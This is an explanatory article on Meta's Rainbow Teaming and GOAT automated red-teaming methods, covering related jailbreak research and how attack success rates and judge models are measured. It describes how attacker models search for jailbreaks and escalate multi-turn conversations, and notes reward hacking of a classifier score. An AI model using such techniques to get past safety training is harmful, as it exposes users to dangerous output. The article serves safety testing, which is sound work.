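# Rainbow Teaming and GOAT: Meta's research on automated red teaming

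## Why did Meta researchers automate the red teaming of language models?

Rainbow Teaming and GOAT (the Generative Offensive Agent Tester) are two methods for finding inputs that make a language model produce harmful output. Researchers at Meta, which develops the Llama models, published both in 2024. In each method, one language model writes the attacks and another receives them. Both are forms of red teaming, the practice of testing a model by trying to make it break its safety rules. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats.

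### How a model learns to refuse, and why refusals fail

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then learns to follow instructions. Developers use safety training to teach it to refuse some requests. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual techniques: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example prompts paired with the desired responses; reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others; and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. In each, the developer selects data that steer the model away from unsafe replies.

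Safety training gives a model a learned tendency to refuse certain requests, and a change of wording can defeat it. An adversarial prompt is an input written to get a response that the developer trained the model not to give. An adversarial prompt that works is called a jailbreak.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks exist. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can be written so that refusing would conflict with the first two aims. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data are far broader than safety training data, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

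To test the idea, they designed attacks around each principle and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the two companies' own red teaming. They also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because the conflict of objectives comes from the training and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has missed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the same explanation to study techniques that a model resists one at a time but may fail to resist in combination.

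If this account is right, a developer cannot list in advance all the forms a successful attack might take, so a person or a program has to search for them.

### What human red teamers do

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how Anthropic used people to red team language models. The company recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Showing two replies gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad one, and Anthropic used their choices to train a model that scores harmfulness. The project collected 38,961 attacks.

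Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than two dollars an attack, so such crowdwork is inexpensive. The work was unevenly distributed, with about 50 of the workers producing roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers also worried about exposing people to disturbing material, so they warned workers beforehand and let them choose topics they could tolerate. In surveys and informal feedback, the workers said they enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions.

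Meta's own effort relied more on specialists. For *Llama 2* (2023), the company assembled over 350 people, including experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights, and repeated the exercise over several months as new internal versions of the model appeared. On average, each new candidate version resisted 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in earlier exercises. This is a good sign for the training, but it means old prompts soon lose most of their value as tests and people have to write new ones.

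According to *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta's generative AI group, manual red teaming usually requires "dozens to hundreds of human annotators" to write prompts and responses over several rounds, which is "extremely costly and slow". Manual testing also rarely covers all of a model's newer features, such as support for languages other than English, as Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, a paper from Amazon. In their tests, non-English conversations exposed up to 195% more safety vulnerabilities than single English prompts.

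Pavlova and colleagues want automation to cover known kinds of risk at scale, which would free human testers to explore new ones. Neither Meta paper proposes eliminating human testers.

### Attacker, target and judge

In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes adversarial prompts for the target, which is the model being tested. A judge model then decides whether a response is harmful, or which of two responses is more harmful.

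Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, state the task compactly. Given a harmful objective, the attacker must find a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1,

where *R* is a response that the target generates to *P*, and the judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Because *R* is a random sample from the responses the target might give, the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

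Rainbow Teaming and GOAT are both black-box methods (the GOAT paper uses the term "closed-box"), meaning that the tester sends prompts and sees only the target model's replies. They therefore work on any model that a tester can send prompts to. A white-box method also uses the model's internal numbers, for example to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful reply more likely. White-box attacks can be very effective, but they may need hundreds of thousands of queries and often produce strings that no person could read. Outsiders also cannot run them directly on a model whose developer keeps its internals private.

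### What earlier automated methods lacked

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University had one model write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. Simple sampling produced half a million questions without anyone writing them by hand, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for questions that worked. The rate rose to over 40%, but the model kept exploiting the same weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. A stronger penalty for drifting from its original behaviour kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them drew offensive replies.

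PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method from Chao, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, needs no training. The attacker proposes a prompt, the target replies and the judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score and tries again. PAIR often needed fewer than twenty queries to find a jailbreak. In tests on 100 harmful behaviours, it succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, an open chatbot, and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2. In each run, the attacker tries to elicit a single behaviour that a person has specified. The attacker can use its earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt without the previous exchanges, so the two never have a multi-turn conversation.

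MART (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), published in November 2023, was Meta's earlier attempt. Ge and colleagues began with about 2,400 handwritten prompts and fine-tuned an attacker and a target, each from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on its previous successes. The researchers then trained the attacker on its new successes and the target on its own safest and most helpful replies. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe replies had fallen by up to 84.7%. MART repaired the weaknesses it found, and its attacker could adapt as the target changed, but it depended on handwritten prompts and repeated training of a large attacker model.

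### The two gaps: variety and conversation

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) objected to the need to fine-tune an attacker in the work of Perez and of Ge, and noted that PAIR requires human effort in proportion to the number of prompts wanted. Their main complaint was that the attacks lacked variety. A narrow collection of attacks leaves other weaknesses undiscovered, and a model trained on it may remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Rainbow Teaming therefore makes variety an explicit aim, searching for a strong prompt for each combination of risk and attack style.

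The twelve authors worked at Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford, and several had two of these affiliations. One of them, Yuning Mao, had also worked on MART. Samvelyan and colleagues first released the paper in February 2024 and published it in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

GOAT starts instead from how people use chatbots. Pavlova and colleagues argued that ordinary users seldom work hard on a single prompt. When a chatbot refuses a request, they rephrase it and try tricks they have seen online, all within the same conversation. Most automated methods searched for a single prompt, so they did not test this behaviour. Perez and colleagues had generated whole dialogues, however, and a 2024 method called Crescendo began with a harmless prompt and gradually escalated the conversation. Pavlova and colleagues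 found that existing methods still lacked an attacker that could switch between techniques according to the target's last reply, as a human red teamer does.

The GOAT preprint, dated 3 October 2024, has ten authors, all of whom worked at Meta. The version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025), lists nine authors and revises the headline figures to include larger target models.

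### How the papers count success

Both papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested prompts or conversations that draw a response judged harmful. Rainbow Teaming tests the prompts in its archive, a grid that stores the best prompt found for each combination of features. GOAT starts with a fixed list of harmful goals. Because the target model's replies vary from run to run, the researchers hold *k* separate conversations for each goal and report ASR@*k*, the share of goals reached in at least one conversation.

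The choice of *k* matters a great deal. Suppose that every conversation succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* conversations then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, this gives 1 − 0.7^10, so an attacker that fails in seven out of ten conversations still has an ASR@10 of about 97%.

Real goals differ in difficulty, so putting the average success rate into the formula overstates ASR@*k* whenever *k* is above one. If attempts succeed 59% of the time on half the goals and 1% of the time on the other half, the average is still 30%. But ten attempts per goal would achieve almost all of the easy goals and fewer than a tenth of the hard ones, for an ASR@10 of about 55%.

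Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreaking data for 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts fell much more slowly for most models, because a few prompts had tiny success rates. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no such group of hard prompts.

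These details limit what a comparison of two success rates can show. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per goal and the other had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, they sent Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful prompts, some of them fairly innocuous, without any disguise. When they tried each prompt 50 times at a setting that makes replies highly random, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. A Rainbow Teaming success rate is likewise not comparable with a GOAT ASR@10, because it describes prompts already selected through a long search, whereas ASR@10 describes goals that the researchers fixed beforehand.

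A shared list of goals solves part of the problem. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. It includes a standard judge and 100 harmless requests on matching topics, which reveal models that refuse too much. Both Meta papers use the benchmark, and researchers still run it on recent models, as *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) does with Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8.

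The judge is the other source of variation. Llama Guard, one of the judges in the Rainbow Teaming paper, is Meta's classifier for labelling model inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. Its first version, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, matched the majority verdict of three human experts 72% of the time and missed 61% of the harmful responses when Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues tested judges on 300 examples. Llama 3 70B, which GOAT uses as its judge, matched the experts' verdict 91% of the time and missed 5.5% of the harmful responses. With the error rates from that test, an attack that truly succeeds half the time would score about 24% under Llama Guard and 53% under Llama 3 70B. The gap would change with different responses or different instructions to the judge.

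## How does Rainbow Teaming find many different attacks, and how well do they work?

Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity search, which means it searches for many good solutions that differ from one another, while most optimisers search for the single best one.

### MAP-Elites

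The algorithm needs a fitness function *f*(*x*), which measures how good a solution *x* is, and a descriptor function *d*(*x*), which records what kind of solution it is. For every kind *z*, it aims to find the solution with the highest *f*(*x*) among those for which *d*(*x*) = *z*. MAP-Elites divides the possible descriptors into the cells of an archive and keeps only the best solution found so far for each cell.

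The search begins with random solutions. It then picks a stored solution at random, alters it slightly, and computes the fitness and descriptor of the result. The descriptor determines which cell the new solution belongs to. If that cell is empty or holds a less fit solution, the new one takes that cell. Over many repetitions, the cells fill up and the solutions in them improve. A solution from one cell can be the ancestor of a better one in a different cell, so researchers in this field call stored solutions "stepping stones".

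Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), describes an earlier project that used MAP-Elites to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The archive divided the pitch into 160 ball positions and paired each with several rival programs. The search varied the starting positions of the ball and players, and kept the situations in which TiZero did worst compared with the rival. In some of these, TiZero shot into its own goal or passed to players who were clearly offside.

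### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

In Rainbow Teaming, the solutions are prompts. The main archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and terrorism, and ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and emotional manipulation. Samvelyan and colleagues had a model write the first prompts, so the search needed no existing dataset, but they wrote examples by hand to teach the mutator each attack style.

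One iteration then runs as follows:

1. The program picks a parent prompt at random from the archive and separately picks a destination cell.
2. The mutator, a Llama 2 70B model, rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. A filter compares the new prompt with its parent using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation. It drops the new prompt if the score reaches 0.6, which removes about 24% of candidates.
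4. The target responds to the new prompt.
5. The judge, also a Llama 2 70B model, compares this response with the one that the destination cell's current prompt drew, and picks the more harmful. It does not see the prompts.
6. The program stores the winning prompt in the cell.

Language models can favour whichever response they read first, so the judge votes four times, twice in each order.

Standard MAP-Elites creates a solution first and then assigns it to a cell. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell in advance, because a classifier could put prompts in the wrong cell and a mutator without instructions might neglect whole categories. The drawback is that no step of the search checks whether a prompt has the style its cell is meant for.

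Choosing the destination also lets the program concentrate on cells that still lack a strong prompt. For this purpose it keeps a fitness score *F*[*z*] for each cell, which is the probability that Llama Guard assigns to the response being unsafe. Samvelyan and colleagues state that sampling favours cells with low fitness, but the formula in their pseudocode is

*p*(*z*) ∝ e^(*F*[*z*]/*t*),

where *t* is a temperature that they set to 0.1. This formula does the opposite. A cell with a score of 0.9 would be e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to come up as a cell with a score of 0.1. The stated behaviour requires a minus sign in the exponent. Samvelyan prints the same formula in the thesis, beside the same comment about favouring weak cells. A missing sign in the text is the likeliest explanation, since a search that almost never visited its weak cells would have struggled to fill over 90%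 of the archive with working prompts. Anyone who implements the pseudocode literally, however, will get a different search from the one that the authors describe.

Each iteration takes seven model calls: two by the mutator, one by the target and four by the judge. A run of 2,000 iterations takes 14,000 calls. Each call handles a batch of prompts, usually 16 according to the paper's discussion of cost and 32 according to its list of settings, so a full run generates between 32,000 and 64,000 candidate prompts to fill 100 cells. Runs typically took about two days on a cluster where the team had access to between 128 and 256 A100 GPUs.

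### Attack results

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B, and about the same share succeeded against Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models with weaker defences, 98% succeeded. The success rate was also 90% or more against the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat, so size gave little protection. These figures are averages over three runs.

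To test whether the archive itself contributed to this, Samvelyan and colleagues ran two simplified versions against Llama 2-chat 7B. In one, the mutator wrote every candidate without seeing an earlier prompt. In the other, it could only modify a prompt within its own cell, so an idea that worked for one risk or style was never tried on another. Both versions had lower success rates than the full method, so reusing earlier prompts and moving them between categories both help.

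The team also tested each finished archive on models other than the one it was built against. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which Llama Guard classified at least one of four responses as unsafe.

| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
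| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

Prompts kept about half of their original success rate on average when tried on a new model, but the range was 1% to 93%. Prompts built against the better-defended Llama models usually worked on weaker models, while those built against weaker models rarely worked on Llama. A developer with a well-defended model therefore learns little from attacks found on a weaker one and has to run the search on their own model. An archive built entirely on an open model can work against a closed one, as the 66% success rate on GPT-4o shows. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that open and closed models do not differ significantly, which is a lot to infer from a single closed model.

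The system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message, greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. With Llama 2's original system prompt, which stresses safety, the success rate against the 7B model fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 95% to 74% with Llama Guard. Meta had already withdrawn this prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. With a version that asked only for helpfulness, the rates were 82% and 93%.

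### Why the filter and the pairwise judge matter

Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts overlap (lower is more varied), rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The archive also compressed about twice as well, which is another sign of repetition. The categories are not mutually exclusive, so without a filter the search can copy one effective prompt into many cells with small changes. However, the filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so two near-identical prompts with different parents can both pass.

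In another experiment, the researchers replaced the pairwise judge with a numerical score. A new prompt replaced the one in its cell whenever Llama Guard gave the resulting response a higher probability of being unsafe. The final archive did better than the standard one when Llama Guard measured success, but worse when GPT-4 did. This is a case of reward hacking, in which an optimiser raises the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The score also has a maximum of 1, so once a cell came close to it, hardly any new prompt could replace the existing one. Pairwise comparison has no such maximum, so the standard search kept updating its archive long after most cells contained a working prompt.

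This experiment started from an existing dataset and used slightly different mutation prompts, so its success rates can't be compared with the main results. The comparison between the two versions is still fair, and it is relevant to later methods that went back to numerical scoring.

### Trivia questions and cybersecurity

Rainbow Teaming can also search for other kinds of failure. For question answering, it searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answered wrongly, using an archive organized by topic, question word and length. A question counted as a success if a judge preferred the 70B version's answer. This is weaker than a verified error, since the larger model can also be wrong. Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the cells, against 90% for a version that wrote each question from scratch, and its questions were more varied.

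For cybersecurity, the archive combined ten tactics from MITRE's catalogue of cyberattack techniques with ten ranges of prompt length. After 200 iterations, the automatic judge marked every prompt in every archive as successful against four Llama and CodeLlama models. Human experts checked one run and put the success rates at 94% and 92% for the two 7B models and 80% for the two larger ones. The judge therefore overstated success by 6 to 20 percentage points, and its scores did not show the difference between the smaller and larger models.

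### What the 92% measures

The search produced 32,000 to 64,000 candidates for 100 cells, an average of at least 320 attempts per cell, and the 92% counts only the final winners. It measures the share of risk and style combinations for which this search can find at least one effective prompt. The chance that any one attempt will succeed could be far lower. Still, most winners worked again when the team resent the archives to their original targets. Between 90% and 96% of the prompts succeeded in at least one of four tries (the diagonal of the table).

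The definition of success matters just as much. GPT-4 was instructed to look for anything offensive, harmful, illegal or inappropriate on the ten risk topics. A response can meet that standard without giving real help to someone who intends harm, and the search can succeed with whatever unsafe reply is easiest to obtain within a category.

Rainbow Teaming's success rate was far below the 92% when it was tested on JailbreakBench, which specifies the harmful behaviours in advance. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for the benchmark's 100 behaviours, apparently with Llama 2-chat 7B as the target, and allowed four responses to each prompt. The benchmark's own classifier classified 8 prompts (0.8%) as successful, covering 7 behaviours. Llama Guard, with the behaviours in its instructions, classified 66 (6.6%) as successful, covering 41 behaviours. The choice of classifier therefore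 changed the number of successful prompts by a factor of about eight. Rainbow Teaming still beat PAIR with the same mutator model, which had 1 success by the first classifier and 14 by the second, from 2,000 prompts.

Rainbow Teaming checked its two main classifiers, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, against people. Four annotators labelled 100 responses from archives built against Llama 2-chat 7B and 70B, some with the safety system prompt and some without. The annotators agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. On average they judged 70% of the responses harmful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard.

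This is reasonable evidence that most of the successes were unsafe responses by the standard used, and if anything, GPT-4 seems to have slightly undercounted them. But the agreement figures are less impressive than they seem, because some agreement would occur by chance. Two people who each labelled 70% of responses harmful at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The same calculation gives 56% for a person and GPT-4, and 61% for a person and Llama Guard, so Llama Guard's agreement with a person was only 17 points above chance, compared with 25 for GPT-4 and for a second person. The four annotators also helped write the paper. They did not know the mix of responses or the classifiers' results, which reduces the risk of bias, but they followed Llama Guard's definitions of harm. The check therefore cannot show whether outsiders would consider the responses seriously harmful.

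Llama Guard counted too many attacks as successful here but missed too many harmful responses in JailbreakBench's test, so no fixed correction would put the two papers' numbers on the same scale. The human check is compatible with the low JailbreakBench scores because Rainbow Teaming is good at finding some unsafe response in almost every category but much worse at obtaining a particular one. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that it makes the method less attractive to people with bad intentions.

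### Limits of the grid, and RainbowPlus

People have to choose the risk categories and attack styles before the search begins, so nothing directs it toward kinds of attack that nobody listed. The grid also limits the number of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues mention hundreds of prompts from a single run, but an archive of 100 cells can supply that many only if users also keep the prompts that later ones replaced. The researchers suggest adding categories, saving earlier versions of the archive or storing several prompts in each cell. The search also needs a lot of computation, which they expect better judges to reduce by needing fewer votes.

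*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) adopted the idea of storing several prompts per cell. The mutator proposes 20 candidates in each iteration, and a small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, estimates the probability that each response is unsafe. Every prompt whose response scores above 0.6 enters the archive without replacing another. After 1,000 iterations against Mistral's Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus had collected an average of 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for the team's own run of Rainbow Teaming. The team ran it all on a single GPU.

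Most of that first gap follows from the rules of the two methods. Rainbow Teaming could keep at most 100 prompts, however many working ones it found and discarded along the way, while RainbowPlus generated about 20,000 candidates and kept roughly half. The extra prompts are useful to a developer who wants training data, but the ratio of 100 to 1 does not measure how much better one search is at finding weaknesses. On this model, the two methods' archives were equally varied when measured on one prompt per cell. RainbowPlus was faster on two of the four models, but on Ministral-8B it took 6.6 hours to Rainbow Teaming's 2.5. Dang and colleagues prove a speed-up over a hypothetical version of Rainbow Teaming that, unlike the original, stores many prompts per cell and compares each new prompt with all of them.

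The second comparison is a success rate of 95.55% against 54.36% on the same model, with starting prompts from the Do-Not-Answer dataset. The 95.55% comes from a variant that reports only the top-scoring prompt in each cell. The standard version, which produced the 10,418 prompts, succeeded 87.39% of the time on that dataset.

Both versions rely on the kind of numerical score that led to reward hacking in the earlier experiment. RainbowPlus partly avoids this problem, because a cell can keep accepting prompts after one has reached the maximum score. However, Llama Guard 3 1B selects the prompts, and the larger Llama Guard 3 8B then measures success. If the two models make the same mistakes, prompts that exploit the first model's mistakes will also be counted as successes by the second. Choosing the top scorer from about 100 prompts per cell makes this more likely. In a separate test on Llama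 2, raising the entry threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 66% to 94%. This shows that the score predicts the related model's verdict, but an unrelated judge or human raters would be needed to show that the responses were more harmful.

Rainbow Teaming scored much lower in Dang and colleagues' experiments than in Meta's. It reached between 36% and 47% on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the starting dataset, and never more than 15% on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Meta's team had reported about 92% on the older Llama 3 8B. The models and judges were different, but the searches also differed. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld their mutation prompts to prevent misuse, so anyone who rebuilds the method has to write new ones. The RainbowPlus experiments used a mutator with 3 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in Meta's, and ran half as many iterations. Dang and colleagues also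 define Rainbow Teaming as producing one candidate per iteration. If their run followed that definition, it tried about 10 candidates per cell, compared with at least 320 in Meta's experiments.

Their result therefore measures one low-budget reconstruction and does not reliably show how Meta's version would have performed on the same models. It does suggest that the published algorithm alone is not enough to reach 90%, and that much of the original success came from the strength of the mutator, its unpublished instructions and the number of attempts.

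## How does GOAT conduct an adversarial conversation, and how often does it succeed?

Rainbow Teaming sends each prompt separately and is poor at eliciting a specific harmful behaviour. GOAT starts with a specific behaviour as its goal and pursues it through a conversation, so each message can respond to the target's last reply.

### One turn of the conversation

The attacker is a general-purpose language model. Pavlova and colleagues give it a system prompt that contains the goal, descriptions of seven known jailbreak techniques, and instructions to reason in a fixed order. Each turn then runs as follows:

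1. The attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply.
2. It writes a thought about how close the conversation has come to the goal.
3. It writes a strategy, which names the technique or combination of techniques it will try next.
4. It writes the message itself.
5. The program passes only the message to the target, and the target replies.
6. The program gives the reply to the attacker, along with a reminder of the goal.

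The program keeps two histories of the conversation. The attacker's history includes all of its reasoning, while the target's contains only the attacker's messages and the target's replies, as in an ordinary chat. After at most five turns, a judge scores every reply. The conversation counts as a success if the judge scores any reply as harmful.

The reasoning steps adapt chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Because the attacker assesses its own progress in these steps, GOAT doesn't need the judge that some other methods use during the conversation. By the team's count, it therefore makes a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo, Microsoft's multi-turn attack.

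In a sample conversation with GPT-3.5, the attacker opened with a harmless-looking request in a fictional setting. It assessed the reply as falling short of the goal and pushed further over the next turns. When GPT-3.5 produced the harmful text but added a criticism of it, the attacker switched techniques to suppress the criticism.

### Seven techniques, stored as text

The seven techniques fall into three groups. Two steer how the reply begins or what wording it may contain. Three mix safe and unsafe requests, which makes the message seem to follow the rules more closely. The other two use fictional framing. Pavlova and colleagues collected the techniques from human red teaming and published research.

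Each technique consists of a name, a definition and some example conversations. The attacker learns to use it by reading this text, without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. A tester who discovers a new technique can add it by writing another description, whereas MART had to retrain its attacker in every round. However, the descriptions take up space in the attacker's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and a longer system prompt is harder for the attacker to follow.

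The attacker model also must not refuse to write attacks. Pavlova and colleagues describe theirs only as a generic helpful-only model. Its training included many requests on the border between harmless and harmful, and the desired response was always to help. It was not trained specifically for red teaming.

In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker overwhelmingly opened with fictional framing. By the last turn, its choices were spread more evenly across the techniques. These counts exclude failed conversations, so they don't show which type of technique works best. The attacker may tend to start with fictional framing whatever the outcome, and the failed conversations could have opened the same way.

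### Success rates in the two versions

The main experiment used the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench as goals, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. The targets ran with their recommended settings and default system prompts. The table gives the percentage of goals achieved in the preprint, with one conversation per goal (ASR@1) and with ten (ASR@10).

| Target | GOAT, ASR@1 | GOAT, ASR@10 | Crescendo, ASR@1 | Crescendo, ASR@10 |
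|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.7 | 91.6 | 40.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46.6 | 87.9 | 31.7 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.7 | 85.3 | 22.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 91.2 | 24.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 | 96.5 | 37.7 | 84.5 |

A simple count over 100 goals would give whole percentages, so the team presumably estimated ASR@10 from more than ten conversations per goal.

The headline result of 97% against Llama 3.1 8B means that GOAT almost always succeeds within ten conversations, but in a single conversation it fails about four times in ten. ASR@10 also understates differences between models. One conversation was about one and a half times as likely to succeed against GPT-4-Turbo as against Llama 2 7B, but after ten conversations the success rates were less than three percentage points apart.

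The two columns also show that some goals are much harder than others. If every goal were equally hard for GPT-4-Turbo, a success rate of 46.6% per conversation would give an ASR@10 of 99.8%. The actual figure was 87.9%, so GOAT typically failed in all ten conversations for about 12% of the goals. A developer would want to know whether those included the most dangerous ones.

In the 2025 ICML version, Pavlova and colleagues reported an ASR@10 of 96% against Llama 3.1 8B, 91% against Llama 3.1 70B and 94% against GPT-4o. The abstract no longer gives a result for GPT-4-Turbo, but it describes the same method with the same number of techniques. The drop from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B may be only rounding, since the preprint's chart shows 96.5%. Adding the two new targets addresses an obvious objection to the preprint, which had tested no Llama model above 8 billion parameters. The 70B model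 resisted the attacks only slightly better than the 8B one. But ten attempts can make quite different models look alike, so without ASR@1 figures for both, it is hard to say how much protection the larger size gave.

### More turns, and the comparison with Crescendo

Success rates rose significantly as the conversations grew longer. Pavlova and colleagues suggest that the target's safety training may hold up less well later in a conversation, and that the attacker has more chances to reinforce or change its approach. Another, simpler reason is that one harmful reply is enough for success, so an extra turn can only raise the rate, even if the attacker learns nothing from the conversation. Five unrelated single prompts would also succeed more often than one, so comparing them with a five-turn conversation would show how much the conversation itself contributes.

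The comparison with Crescendo avoids this problem because both methods could send at most five requests per conversation. Meta's researchers rebuilt Crescendo and replaced its original attacker, GPT-4, with their own helpful-only model. GOAT had a higher success rate against all five targets, by 8 to 22 percentage points when each method had one conversation and by 11 to 17 points when each had ten.

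However, the limit of five requests favours GOAT, because Crescendo escalates gradually and needs more turns to reach its peak. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), which introduced Crescendo, examined a three-question conversation that had worked on Llama 2 70B. It estimated that the model was 99.9% likely to comply with the last question after both earlier ones, but only 17.3% likely without the first. Crescendo therefore depends on its early turns, even though they rarely produce anything harmful themselves.

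The original Crescendo had ten rounds and could rephrase refused questions up to ten times. Russinovich and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 50 tasks. Against GPT-4, it succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, and at least once on 98% of tasks. Meta's version scored 31.7% and 70.9% respectively. The tasks, judges and versions of GPT-4 differed, so the five-turn limit may explain only part of the drop. In a separate test on 15 tasks, Crescendo's quickest successful run usually took fewer than five turns, but on two tasks it took six or seven against GPT-4. A five-turn limit would have prevented success on those two and cut short many slower runs on the others.

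Meta's experiment is good evidence that GOAT finds more jailbreaks than Crescendo when the number of requests is small, which matters to a developer who wants to test many goals cheaply. The experiment doesn't show which method would find more with ten or twenty turns.

### What counts as a success

Ten conversations of five turns produce up to 50 replies for each goal, and a single harmful reply counts as success. This is a sensible measure of what a persistent user could obtain, since that user also needs only one success, but a poor guide to how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

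Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies using this kind of metric include a baseline in which the tester repeats the plain request the same number of times. The preprint compares GOAT only with Crescendo, so it does not show how many of the 100 goals a tester could have reached by asking directly 50 times.

The measured success rate also depends on which replies the judge considers. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research, counts a conversation as a success only if the final reply is harmful. It attributes part of the difficulty of multi-turn attacks to "intent drift", in which a conversation moves away from its harmful goal. It argues that methods such as GOAT are especially prone to drift because they base each message on the target's last reply, so a harmless answer can lead them off course. Judging only the final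 reply penalises drift but misses any earlier harmful reply. Meta's rule counts those earlier replies, so with the same judge it gives the same score or a higher one.

The chance that the judge wrongly flags a harmless reply also grows with the number of replies. When Chao and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B as a judge for JailbreakBench, it wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless responses. If the judge made independent errors at that rate, a conversation with five harmless replies would have a 46% chance of counting as a success. The real errors must have been rarer or concentrated in a few conversations, because only 30.7% of conversations with Llama 2 7B counted as successes. The benchmark's test set also included harmless examples chosen to resemble harmful ones, which are harder to classify than plain refusals. But even a 1% error rate would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm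 in 50 harmless replies.

The judge receives the original goal and one reply at a time, so it may also miss harmful information that the target spreads over several replies. The preprint reports no human check of GOAT's conversations, so it is unknown which of the two kinds of error is more common.

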